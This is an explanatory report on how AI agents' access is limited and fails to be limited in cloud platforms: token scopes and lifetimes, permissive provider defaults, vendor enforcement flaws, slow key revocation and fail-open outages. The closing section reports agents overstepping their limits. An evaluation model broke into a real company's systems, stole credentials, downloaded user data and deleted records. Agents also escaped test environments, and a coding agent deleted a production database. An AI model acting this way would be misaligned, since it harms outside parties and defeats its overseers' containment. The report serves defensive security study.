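Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment. A project token for the test environment would not have reached the production database. But Crane's token was for changing domains. If those domains belonged to the production environment, even the narrowest of the three token types would have needed access to production, and nothing in the documentation suggests that this token would have been blocked from deleting the volume. Abdelwahab wrote that the right scope existed, but while a token could be limited to the right environment, it apparently could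 not be limited to changing domains. Railway (2026) had announced OAuth access in January, with a choice of workspaces and projects, but it was for outside applications acting on a user's behalf, and its three access levels are much coarser than "change domains".

A Railway customer, mariocodesforfun, had asked on the company's forum whether it offered read-only access. The customer was told that a token should inherit its user's permissions, which suggests that customers could restrict an agent by creating its token under a second user with a weaker role. However, restrictions on people do not always apply to tokens. Railway warns that turning on access groups, which hide projects from some members, does not change what a workspace token can reach.

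Railway recovered the data and changed how deletion works. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, customers have 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API. Railway (2025) had announced the same grace period the previous August, but it covered only deletions made through the website's dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups and planned to make each token's scope clearer.

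These changes would probably have spared PocketOS most of the damage. But they do not narrow the effective boundary, since the documentation still lists the same three types of token, none of which limits operations. An undo button also doesn't help if an agent copies customer data to the wrong place.

### Tokens that outlive their tasks

Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS token as long-lived. If it had expired soon after the domain changes Crane created it for, it would not have worked when the agent found it. A ten-minute task uses a sixth of a one-hour token's life, but only about 0.002% of a one-year token's. For the rest of that year, the token is a risk with no benefit unless another task needs it.

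People often fail to revoke tokens even after they leak. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets such as tokens, keys and passwords, retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked a year later. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) found that 77% of secrets discovered in 2025 were still valid, compared with 70% from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. If the yearly groups are comparable, most revocation happens within the first year, and a secret that survives it is likely to keep working for years. GitGuardian says teams leave secrets active because they fear breaking live systems that depend on them.

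Tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often hold this kind of credential. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. This is compatible with GitGuardian's much higher figure of 64%, because GitGuardian retested only secrets already known to work, while the survey's total includes everything identified as a secret.

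Servers that agents reach over the internet use a different mix of authentication methods. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined almost 8,000 of them. About 41% required no authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30% used OAuth, so OAuth accounted for about half of those that required authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found OAuth on only 34 of the 414 servers it audited. Some of the servers with fixed tokens used predictable or even empty values, which offer no real protection. The audit may have included a disproportionate number of servers without authentication because they are easier to examine.

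All three studies counted credentials by type but did not measure how much access each one allowed. An OAuth token can have a much broader scope than a fixed key. OAuth's main advantage here is that it makes expiry and consent routine. A one-hour limit on access tokens gives only partial protection if the program also holds a refresh token, which it can use to get new ones. When a user withdraws an application's access at Railway, the refresh token stops working immediately, but any access token already issued can work for up to another hour.

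Renewing a token can also change its scope. *IceCube Takes Flight with Pelican* (2026) describes how the team behind the IceCube neutrino observatory tried to use Keycloak, a widely used identity program, to issue tokens for data transfers. Keycloak kept only one adjustable scope per user across all of that user's sessions. When one session requested a new scope, the others got it the next time they renewed their tokens. The team stopped using Keycloak to issue these tokens. If two agents work for the same user, a bug like this could give one agent the access that the user meant for the other.

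### One token, many holders

Some organisations give one token to all their employees and agents. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes the consequences. The logs show every action under the same identity, so nobody can tell who or what took it. Having to update every user's settings discourages people from replacing the token. A leak from any one machine exposes the whole organisation's access. If 50 machines each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the token in a year, the chance that at least one does is 39%.

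Attribution can fail even when only one person and one agent share a token, and *Agent Authenticator* lists this as a separate kind of failure. At PocketOS, Railway's interface treated the deletion like any request from a person's command line or a build job. Koishybayev and colleagues found a similar problem with other secrets in build systems, where every step in a GitHub workflow could read all the secrets the workflow mentioned, including those intended for a different step.

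A software company that connects to its customers' accounts concentrates this risk, even if each customer has a separate token. Salesloft owned Drift, a chat tool that companies put on their websites and connected to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. The Record reports that, according to Salesloft, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, later that year got into Drift's systems on AWS, and stole customers' tokens from there. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

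*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the thefts that followed. Between about 8 and 18 August 2025, the intruder used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for keys and passwords to other systems. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid, and the theft did not depend on a flaw in its core platform.

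Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline. The company used Drift to let website visitors contact it. With the credential for that connection, the intruder could list the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, look up details of its users, and download the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Neither Google's report nor Cloudflare's lists the scopes on the stolen tokens, so it is unclear whether a narrower scope was available. But a chat tool that passes on visitors' messages seems to have little need to export a company's support history.

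The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, because customers sometimes paste tokens into support requests. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. A read-only token may therefore lead a thief to other tokens that can write, so its scope does not limit everything the thief could eventually do.

Scopes did contain part of the damage. The intruder also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that those tokens could reach only the accounts that customers had connected to Drift, not others in the same organisation.

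Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days before they notified Cloudflare. Cloudflare later began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week, which might not have stopped this theft. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account four and a half days before taking the support cases, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have fallen within that period about 65% of the time. Even then, it would have helped only if the intruder could not get the new token from Drift. Cloudflare also recommends restricting outside companies' connections to known network addresses, which is a kind of data perimeter.

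## What do providers leave open by default?

The study of GitHub's build system showed that customers rarely change a default, so most customers' agents run within the limits the provider chose. A single default can therefore set the limits for thousands of agents.

Microsoft's Azure cloud also creates long-lived keys by default with each resource in Foundry, its platform for hosted AI. Datadog reports that 97% of Azure organisations keep this default, which leaves the keys available to any developer. The 97% presumably covers only organisations with Foundry resources, since only 16% of the Azure organisations in Datadog's sample used hosted AI services in September 2026.

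Other clouds have lower figures. Among organisations that use Amazon Bedrock, 17% use its long-lived keys, and nearly half of Gemini users have the equivalent from Google. These figures count keys in use, while the Azure figure counts keys that are available, so the comparison exaggerates how much the default changes people's habits. But availability is the relevant measure for containment, because an agent could find and use a key that no employee remembers, as happened with the token at PocketOS.

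### Roles that agent platforms create

Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, runs customers' agents and supplies their memory, a place to run code and an identity. Its starter toolkit sets up a new agent with a single command and creates a role for it if the developer doesn't supply one. Unit 42 found that the automatically created role gave the agent access to resources across the whole AWS account, when the agent needed only its own.

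An agent with this role could download the packaged software of other agents and of unrelated programs. It could start any other agent in the account, including one with more privileges, and run code in any of the account's code interpreters. Those interpreters have their own roles, so the agent could use permissions that its own broad role lacked, as in the confused deputy problem. The agent could also read or alter other agents' memories if it knew their identifiers, and Unit 42 showed that it could find these using the role's other permissions.

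The interpreter's role also determined the damage in a separate case. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes two flaws in AgentCore's programming kit that could expose an interpreter's credentials, but only if the customer had attached a role to the interpreter.

AWS did not dispute Unit 42's finding. It replied that the automatic roles "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Elsewhere, AWS describes the agent's role as something the customer configures. It advises customers to narrow agents' roles using logs of past activity and to cap them with permissions boundaries.

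The role did not change after the warning. Torkura (2026) wrote in *AgentCore or AgentSore* on 22 June that the toolkit still shipped with the role, seven months after Unit 42's report to AWS. A developer who chooses the toolkit to avoid working out permissions may never read the page about them, and the role does not expire when the agent moves from testing to production.

Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine had a similar default. According to Unit 42's *Double Agents*, agents ran under an identity that Google creates and manages, which could read every file in every storage bucket in the customer's project. The identity could also download restricted software belonging to Google. On such a platform, the agent that summarises sales reports could have read the payroll and contracts too, even if its operator had written every policy correctly.

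Google revised its documentation, changed the deployment process and advised customers to replace the default identity with one of their own. Replacing it lets a customer grant the agent only the permissions it needs, but customers who never see the advice keep the default identity.

People, as well as agents, can exploit these identities. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found in *Double Agent* that the default configuration of two Vertex AI features, including Agent Engine, let users with few privileges gain the privileges of a Google-managed identity. An operator who gives a junior colleague limited access to an agent may therefore also give them the agent's access.

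### Protection that is off until someone turns it on

Supabase hosts databases for websites and apps. A site built on it can send requests directly from a visitor's browser to the database, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. Supabase designed that key to be public, so two checks in the database have to protect the data. A grant determines whether a role, such as the one for visitors who haven't logged in, can use a table. Row-level security then determines which rows that role can see or change.

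Under Supabase's old default, the role for anonymous visitors could read, add, change and delete data in every new table in the database's standard area. Row-level security was the only protection against this. In a review of the previous year's security work, Supabase (2026) said it turned row-level security on automatically for tables created in its dashboard. Customers who created tables in other ways had to turn it on themselves or set up a rule to do so automatically. Supabase also labelled unprotected tables in the dashboard and emailed their owners.

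Three weeks after that review, the security company Wiz examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had just gone viral. Its founder had said that AI wrote all the code. Wiz's report, *Hacking Moltbook*, says that row-level security was missing, so anyone with the public key could read and change the entire database. The database contained access tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, tens of thousands of email addresses, and private messages between agents, some of which included keys for OpenAI's services.

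Because of Moltbook's missing protection, a stranger could have impersonated any agent on the site or edited the posts that thousands of other agents were reading. The agents were run by other people, who had no way to inspect the database settings.

Wiz reported the problem on the evening of 31 January 2026. Moltbook secured the first tables within an hour and a half, but fixing the rest took three more rounds and another hour and a half. After the first round, private messages were still open. Once those were secured, outsiders could still edit posts, and Wiz then found more exposed tables. The fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended would have spared Moltbook most of this search for open tables.

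Broken access control, the general problem at Moltbook, is common in software written by AI. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found it in 64% of the AI-built applications it examined. The category includes every kind of error in deciding who may do what, so the figure does not show how many errors began with a provider's default.

In April, Supabase (2026) announced that new tables would no longer get the automatic grants. The change began rolling out gradually as the default for new projects on 30 May. Existing projects were due to follow on 30 October, a date that Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) confirmed ten days beforehand. Supabase explained that when it launched, a person reviewed each database change and turned on row-level security in the process. Now agents and scripts also create tables, often without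 human review. According to Knight's *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (2026), AI agents create 60% of new Supabase databases.

The two checks combine as follows:

| New table | Grant to anonymous visitors | Row-level security | What a stranger with the public key can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old default, created in the dashboard | Yes | On | Nothing until the owner writes a rule allowing it |
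| Old default, created another way | Yes | Off | Read, change and delete everything in the table |
| New default, created another way | No | Off | Nothing |
| The same table after someone grants read access | Yes, for reading | Off | Read everything in the table |

An agent can easily cause the situation in the last row. When a request fails because a grant is missing, the error message includes the command that would add it. Supabase intends this to let agents correct their own mistakes, but an agent that runs the command without turning on row-level security exposes the table. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant and row-level security as a single unit, and its published instructions for agents include the grant, but the database doesn't enforce that advice. The new default still helps because a person or agent now has to run an explicit command to open the table, and a reviewer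 can search the code for that command.

### Old keys that gained access to Gemini

For more than a decade, Google told developers that its API keys were not secrets. A Google Maps key, for example, identified the project to bill, and developers pasted it into public web pages as Google instructed. By default, a new key was "unrestricted", meaning it worked with every Google API switched on in the project.

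Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* explains how this became dangerous. When someone turned on the Gemini API in a project, the project's existing unrestricted keys began to work for Gemini too, and Google did not warn the project's owner. Anyone who copied such a key from a web page could read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, or use the AI models at the owner's expense.

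Suppose an operator gave an agent an unrestricted key in 2022 so that it could look up addresses on Google Maps. Three years later, a colleague turns on Gemini in the same project and uploads some contracts. The agent's key now gives access to the contracts, though nobody has changed the key or the agent. A review in 2022 would have found nothing wrong, because the access did not exist yet. AWS's mistaken change to its support policy also changed the limits on access to customers' accounts without the customers changing anything.

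Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys. In an archive of public web pages from November 2025, Leon found 2,863 live keys with access to Gemini. Their owners included financial institutions, security companies and Google, which had published one of its keys by February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The true total is probably higher, because the archive does not cover the whole web. The count does not show how many of the projects had private files that could be reached with the key.

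The financial harm is easier to see, though the evidence consists of individual reports. *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*, from Tech Newsday, cites a Reddit user who reported that a stolen key led to US$82,314 in charges in two days. The user normally spent $180 a month.

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, and then began blocking the exposed keys from using Gemini. On 19 June 2026, Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini.

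*Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), from Truffle Security, reports that Google now requires developers who create a key in the Google Cloud console to choose at least one restriction. Google planned to stop accepting standard keys for Gemini by September, in favour of a new type that works only with Gemini by default.

Owners of old keys could still misconfigure them. In its notice, Google told them to restrict an existing key to the Gemini API, which is sensible if the key is private. But if the key is already on a public web page, anyone who finds it there can still use it to access Gemini, so the owner needs to replace it, as Truffle Security recommends.

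### Whether safer defaults work

In the Vertex AI research, a Google default kept the agent out of employees' email, though its operator had done nothing to prevent access. Tokens on the machines that hosted agents had scopes covering Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit those scopes. But a request also needed a matching IAM permission, and Google granted none by default, which Unit 42 called an effective boundary. The protection would shrink if an administrator later granted such a permission for another purpose, since the scope would not limit it.

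A safer default helps only if it covers every way of creating the resource. Supabase automatically turned on row-level security for tables created in the dashboard, where a person was already looking at the table and any warning label, but not for tables created through the scripts and tools that agents use. The new rule on grants works inside the database, so it applies to tables created by people, scripts and agents.

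The responses to the other cases suggest that changing a default protects customers better than warning them about it. AWS's warning about the AgentCore role helps only customers who read it and write a new role. Google's refusal of unrestricted keys protected even owners who had never heard of the problem, although it may have broken some of their programs. Counts of exposed tables and working keys before and after the changes would be stronger evidence than this comparison, because they would also show how often customers restore access that the provider has closed.

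A good new default may take years to reach most of what an agent can access. Supabase's change leaves old grants on existing tables unless the owner removes them. Old credentials also persist for years. In Datadog's data, the share of AWS users (identities with their own long-term credentials) whose access keys were more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

### The case for permissive defaults

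Providers have a reasonable motive for open defaults, since the product then works the first time someone tries it. Supabase says its old grants were convenient because a new table immediately showed up in the customer's app. A beginner who gets a permission error instead may give up or choose a competitor.

This argument is weak for AgentCore. The toolkit creates the agent's memory store and software repository, so it has the information to write a role that names only those two. Such a role should work just as well on the first day, since access to every other agent's memory doesn't help a new agent start.

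The argument is stronger for Vertex AI, because Google cannot know which storage buckets a customer's agent will need. If the agent began with no access to storage, its first attempt to read a file would fail and the developer would have to choose which buckets to allow. A hurried developer might allow all of them, but that would be no worse than the default Unit 42 found, and developers who chose carefully would be much better off.

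Compatibility is a better reason for caution about changing defaults. Customers build software that relies on a default, and it breaks if the provider removes the default. In *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*, a post on Google's developer forum, a student named Saurav_Sharma reported that Google's new keys failed with standard programming tools and asked for one of the older type. Google's staff asked which tools were involved. One complaint does not show how common the problem was, but providers fear this kind of breakage.

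Providers can often avoid that disruption by checking what customers use. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) announced that an optional query interface, previously on by default, would be off in new projects. Supabase would also turn it off in existing projects more than 30 days old that had never received a request through it. Projects that used the interface would keep it. Google similarly blocked dormant API keys from 7 May, several weeks before it rejected all unrestricted ones. This method can still cause problems for customers who need something only rarely, but it spares most people who rely on the old default.

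Open defaults are harder to close for apps already on people's phones, because developers cannot make every user install an update. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, had this problem with App Check, which tests whether a request comes from a genuine copy of an app. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reports that Firebase would turn the check on for every project using its AI Logic service, which connects apps to Gemini. Developers whose released apps lacked App Check could delay the change until 21 January 2027 at the latest, but Firebase warned that access to Gemini would remain open to abuse during the delay.

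Compatibility can justify delaying a safer default for existing software, but it is a poor reason to give new resources an unsafe one, since no software depends on them yet. Supabase followed this reasoning when it changed the default for new projects five months before changing it for existing ones. AWS could do the same with the AgentCore toolkit by giving newly created agents a narrower role without changing the roles of agents that are already running.

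## What happens when the vendor's own enforcement is wrong?

An operator can replace a bad default or narrow a broad token, but can't fix an enforcement flaw by changing settings, because the vendor's software grants access even when the settings are correct. The software may accept a token it should reject, send one customer's data to another, or keep allowing access after the customer has withdrawn permission. If the authorization service stops working, the vendor has to either refuse every request or let every request through.

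### A token that worked in other companies' accounts

Microsoft's business customers manage user identities with Entra ID. Each customer has a separate directory, or tenant, and a token from one tenant should not give access to another. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema describes discovering in July 2025 that an old Microsoft service for managing tenants did not properly check which tenant a certain kind of internal token came from. Someone with such a token from their own tenant could act as an administrator in almost any other.

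Customers had no setting that could prevent this. For example, Conditional Access, the Entra ID feature that lets a customer refuse logins from unknown devices, did not apply to these tokens. Each token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it sooner. If an agent had obtained one, the service would have treated the agent as an administrator, regardless of the limits on the agent's own identity.

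Customers also could not find out afterwards whether anyone had used the flaw to read their directory, because the old service did not log reads. Changes usually left a log entry, but under the name of a real administrator. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal telemetry. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft told customers in its notice that they did not need to do anything, and SecurityWeek argues that the notice disguised a far greater threat.

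Microsoft's email service had accepted forged tokens in 2023, when a hacking group known as Storm-0558 signed its own with a stolen Microsoft key. The group read mail at US government departments and other organisations. The State Department noticed first, using detailed logs that came with a more expensive Microsoft licence. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft began a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, but Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the Entra ID flaw went undetected throughout it.

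### Data that reaches the wrong customer or the wrong agent

Asana makes project-management software and runs an MCP server that lets AI tools work with its customers' projects. On 4 June 2025, Asana found a bug in the server that could show one organisation's data to users at another, and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025), citing Asana's disclosure, says the exposure stayed within each user's permissions. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, the exposure lasted a month and may have included discussions and uploaded files. An agent connected to the server could have received another company's files during ordinary work, even if both companies had chosen the right settings.

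Some flaws of this kind appear only under heavy traffic. The vulnerability database Vulners lists a 2026 flaw in an identity gateway run by the networking company Extreme Networks. The gateway could intermittently return another customer's data to someone with a valid key. The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of nearly simultaneous requests. A customer who tested the gateway with one request at a time would probably have missed the flaw.

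A vendor can also fail to separate two agents that belong to the same customer. Dialogflow CX is Google's platform for building chatbots and voice assistants, which companies use for customer service, health care and finance, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Developers can add their own Python code to an agent in Code Blocks. An administrator can give a developer permission to edit just one agent.

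Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) shows that anyone allowed to edit one agent in a Google project could read conversations with the project's other agents and control their replies, for example to ask users for passwords. Google ran the Code Blocks of every agent in a project in one shared environment, where code from one agent could replace the software that ran the others' code. The flaw did not reach other customers' projects. The Hacker News (2026) contrasts it with the many recent AI flaws that work by fooling the model. A model that was harder to fool would not have helped, because this flaw did not involve the model.

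The customer could not see or control the shared environment, and Google's logs did not record the change. The environment had open internet access even if the customer had put the agent behind Google's data perimeter. Varonis, which sells data security software, knew of no exploitation before Google fixed the flaw.

Google had already fixed a related flaw in Dialogflow CX in February 2025. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), a developer with a certain permission on one agent could gain privileges across the project. In both cases, a customer who limited someone to one agent could reasonably have thought the other agents were safe.

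### Revoked keys that still work

When an agent misbehaves, its operator will want to cut off its access at once. But a large vendor has to copy each change to many servers, and each server applies the old rule until it receives the change.

Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured this delay for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after the deletion, with a median of around 16 minutes. Other credentials stopped working much sooner:

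| Credential | Approximate time until it stopped working |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes |
| New type of Gemini key | 1 minute |
| Google service account key | 5 seconds |
| AWS access key | 4 seconds |

The AWS figure comes from earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, which Leon cites.

A deleted Google key may still work after a request using it has been refused. One minute after deletion, Google's servers accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. Even at 5%, a program that kept trying would have a better than even chance of getting through within 14 attempts, if each request had an independent chance of success. Agents often retry failed requests, so an operator should not assume that the first error has stopped the agent.

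Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". As Leon understands it, Google regards the delay as a known property of the system, not a security problem. Google's deletion screen weakens that defence by telling users that a deleted key can no longer be used. Google also revokes its other credentials in a minute or less, so the size of its network does not explain a delay of 23 minutes. Leon advises customers to assume deletion takes 30 minutes and to watch the key's usage during that time.

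A delay of a few seconds can matter too. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, and Agavriloae found that a deleted AWS key could be used to create new credentials before it stopped working. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* explains that an identity with the right permissions could in theory notice a new restriction and reverse it before it takes effect. This is a strong reason never to let an agent edit its own permissions, even if the operator expects to be able to withdraw that power quickly.

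The same delay affects policies and roles. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns customers that changes may not be visible everywhere immediately and advises them to check that a change has spread before they depend on it. For the service that manages encryption keys, AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* says the delay is usually less than a few seconds but can be several minutes. Because the delay is documented, an operator can plan to wait before starting an agent under a newly narrowed policy. Knowing about the delay helps less in an emergency, when the agent is already running.

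### When the authorization service goes down

A service that cannot check a request must either refuse it (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). Failing closed follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. It is also better for containment, because the agent gains nothing from the breakdown, but it stops legitimate work too.

Google Cloud had an outage on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's account of it. A program called Service Control is part of the system that checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's usage quota. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added code to it for new quota checks. The rollout didn't expose a fault in this code because the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change.

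On 12 June someone at Google made such a change, and the new entry had blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) describes services that could not get proper authorization during the outage.

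Google promised to redesign Service Control to "fail open", so that it still serves requests when one of its checks breaks. Failing open is sensible for a quota check, because the worst result is probably that some customers briefly exceed their allowance. But if a permission check failed open, an agent that summarises sales reports could overwrite the payroll file. Google did not specify which checks the promise covers, so an operator who relies on its permissions would need to ask.

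Failing open is riskier than the rarity of outages suggests. Three hours of outages a year is 0.03% of the time, so a single forbidden request would almost never coincide with one. But an agent that kept retrying would still be trying when an outage came, and the request would go through.

Failing closed does not fully contain an agent either. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* notes that the main failure did not directly affect customers' existing machines, but that IAM was among the services returning errors. An agent already running on one of those machines could have kept using services outside Google while its operator might have been unable to change its Google permissions. Some customers also lost their monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud. Google's status page went down too, and the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

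### How common vendor flaws are

By simple count, customers make far more access control mistakes than vendors do. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found excess permission in nearly half of their applications, while public lists of cloud providers' flaws have only a few hundred entries. The best-known list, Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database*, had about 70 issues at its launch in 2022, according to SoS-VO's *New Vulnerability Database Catalogs Cloud Security Issues*. Attacking Cloud Service Providers' *Case Study Library*, part of an online textbook, listed 275 in 2026.

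These totals are almost certainly too low. According to Security Point Break (2026), Microsoft fixed eight critical flaws in its cloud services in May 2026 without customers having to act. Some may not have involved access control, and the month may have been unusual. But if one company can fix eight in a month, 275 is unlikely to be close to the total for every provider over many years.

The gap exists mainly because providers did not usually disclose such flaws in the past. Flaws usually enter the public record through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each one a number. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a 2019 rule allowed a number for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it. Vendors can usually fix an enforcement flaw on their own servers, so most such flaws fell outside the rule.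 Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges that cloud providers generally did not disclose flaws of this kind.

Microsoft then began issuing CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to take any action. Google Cloud later adopted the same policy, as SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports. Neither policy requires CVE numbers for less serious flaws. CVE records can also appear late. The one for the earlier Dialogflow flaw appeared in December 2025, ten months after Google fixed the flaw.

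Wiz tries to fill the gap with a database of volunteer contributions, and each entry needs a public reference. If a provider finds a flaw itself and fixes it without disclosing it, volunteers have nothing to cite. The database therefore measures how much outside researchers find and publish, and its growth may reflect more research as much as more flaws.

A count of flaws is also a poor guide to risk, because one vendor flaw can affect every customer at once. A fairer comparison would multiply the number of customers exposed by the time each was exposed. The Entra ID flaw exposed nearly every tenant in the world, but for how long is unknown. Attacking Cloud Service Providers' *Archived source #246*, a database entry for the flaw, has blank fields for the period when it was exploitable and for known exploitation.

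The customer-side causes in Google Cloud's report add up to 92.7% of the incidents on its platform. If that classification is right, flaws in Google's own enforcement caused at most 7.3%. However, intrusions that left no logs may be missing from the data, and Google has an interest in how it assigns blame. The evidence still suggests that customer error gives agents too much access more often than vendor flaws do. It doesn't show that vendor flaws are rare enough to ignore when a single mistake would do serious damage.

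### Fixing a flaw for everyone at once

The vendor's great advantage is that it can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Mollema reported the Entra ID flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. No customer had to install anything or even know about the problem. Repairs left to each company can take months, as Verizon found with weak passwords and misconfigured permissions.

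But how quickly a flaw is fixed depends on the vendor's priorities. Varonis reported the Dialogflow flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and did not complete the fix until June, about seven months after the report. A customer who had known about the flaw could have removed Code Blocks or limited who could edit any agent in the project, but Varonis did not publish its findings until July. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is standard practice because it keeps attackers from learning of it, but it also means that operators may be exposed for months without warning.

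A central fix can't prevent misuse that happens before anyone finds the flaw. Customers still have to look for signs of that misuse, often without the necessary logs. Varonis and Google advised Dialogflow customers to review past changes to their agents, but someone who had exploited the flaw could have restored the original settings.

### What a proof about the engine covers

Some vendors try to rule out whole classes of error before anyone can exploit them. AWS's rebuilt authorization engine is the most ambitious case. Its proof establishes that for every list of policies *P* and every request *r*,

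engine(*P*, *r*) = specification(*P*, *r*)

This is a much stronger guarantee than testing can give because it covers every possible input. It also makes later changes safer. Chakarov and colleagues optimized the engine repeatedly, proving each new version correct, and never saw an optimization cause a wrong answer.

The guarantee depends on some assumptions. In production, AWS runs a Java translation of the proved code. The team tested the translator extensively but did not prove it correct. The proof also assumes that about 1,500 lines the team wrote to describe the behavior of Java's standard library are accurate.

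The specification can be wrong as well. One of the seven mismatches with the old engine arose because the team left milliseconds out of dates and times. They thought that precision was unnecessary because policy changes take seconds to spread. The proof could not reveal this mistake because the new code matched its specification.

The published specification also leaves out part of the decision. A role with a permissions boundary needs an allow from both its own policy and the boundary, but the specification requires only one, so some further step must combine the answers. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) formally describes how the different types of policy interact and uses this description in a tool for analysing policies. Such a model helps predict what AWS will decide, but it does not prove how the production code behaves.

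Cedar, AWS's open-source engine, has a weaker guarantee because its developers proved properties of a formal model but only tested the production code against it. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that they found four bugs while building the model and proving the policy checker sound, and that testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. The AWS team argues that its own method gives more assurance because it generates the production code from the code it has proved.

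Even a correct engine depends on the service around it, and the failures described above all happened outside the part that a proof like AWS's covers:

| Case | Where enforcement failed |
|---|---|
| Entra ID | The service accepted an identity from the wrong tenant |
| Asana | The service could return another customer's data |
| Dialogflow CX | One agent's code could change other agents' behaviour without permission to edit them |
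| Google API keys | Some servers still treated a deleted key as valid |
| Google Cloud outage | The checking program crashed before it could answer |

None of these happened at AWS, but a verified engine would not have prevented them there either. Even a perfect engine would have applied AWS's mistaken 2021 support-staff policy as written.

The proof is still valuable because an error in the engine could affect every service that uses it. An operator can reasonably treat a verified engine as one of the most reliable parts of a vendor's access control. The parts around it deserve more suspicion, especially old interfaces like the one behind the Entra ID flaw, environments that several agents share, and new connections built for AI tools.

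## What happened when AI agents met a boundary that was not there?

In 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had used access they were not meant to have. Agents in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, found an internet connection that should have been off. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment through flaws in another company's software. At Amazon, a coding agent worked under a role with broader permissions than its engineer expected. All of these agents were trying to complete the tasks people had given them.

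### An internet connection that nobody had switched off

AI companies hire Irregular to test models for security risks before release. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent gets a fictional story and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". During the tests, the companies usually switch off the filters that block hacking in their released products, so that they can measure what the model can do. Containment then depends heavily on how well the test environment is isolated.

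Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which that isolation was missing. Anthropic's prompt told its Claude models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. Anthropic blames a misconfiguration in the environment and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

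The prompt probably made matters worse, because it gave the models a false reason to treat any computer they could reach as part of the exercise.

The harm Anthropic considered most serious occurred because Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and broke into the real company's systems instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added, in a fuller assessment, that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

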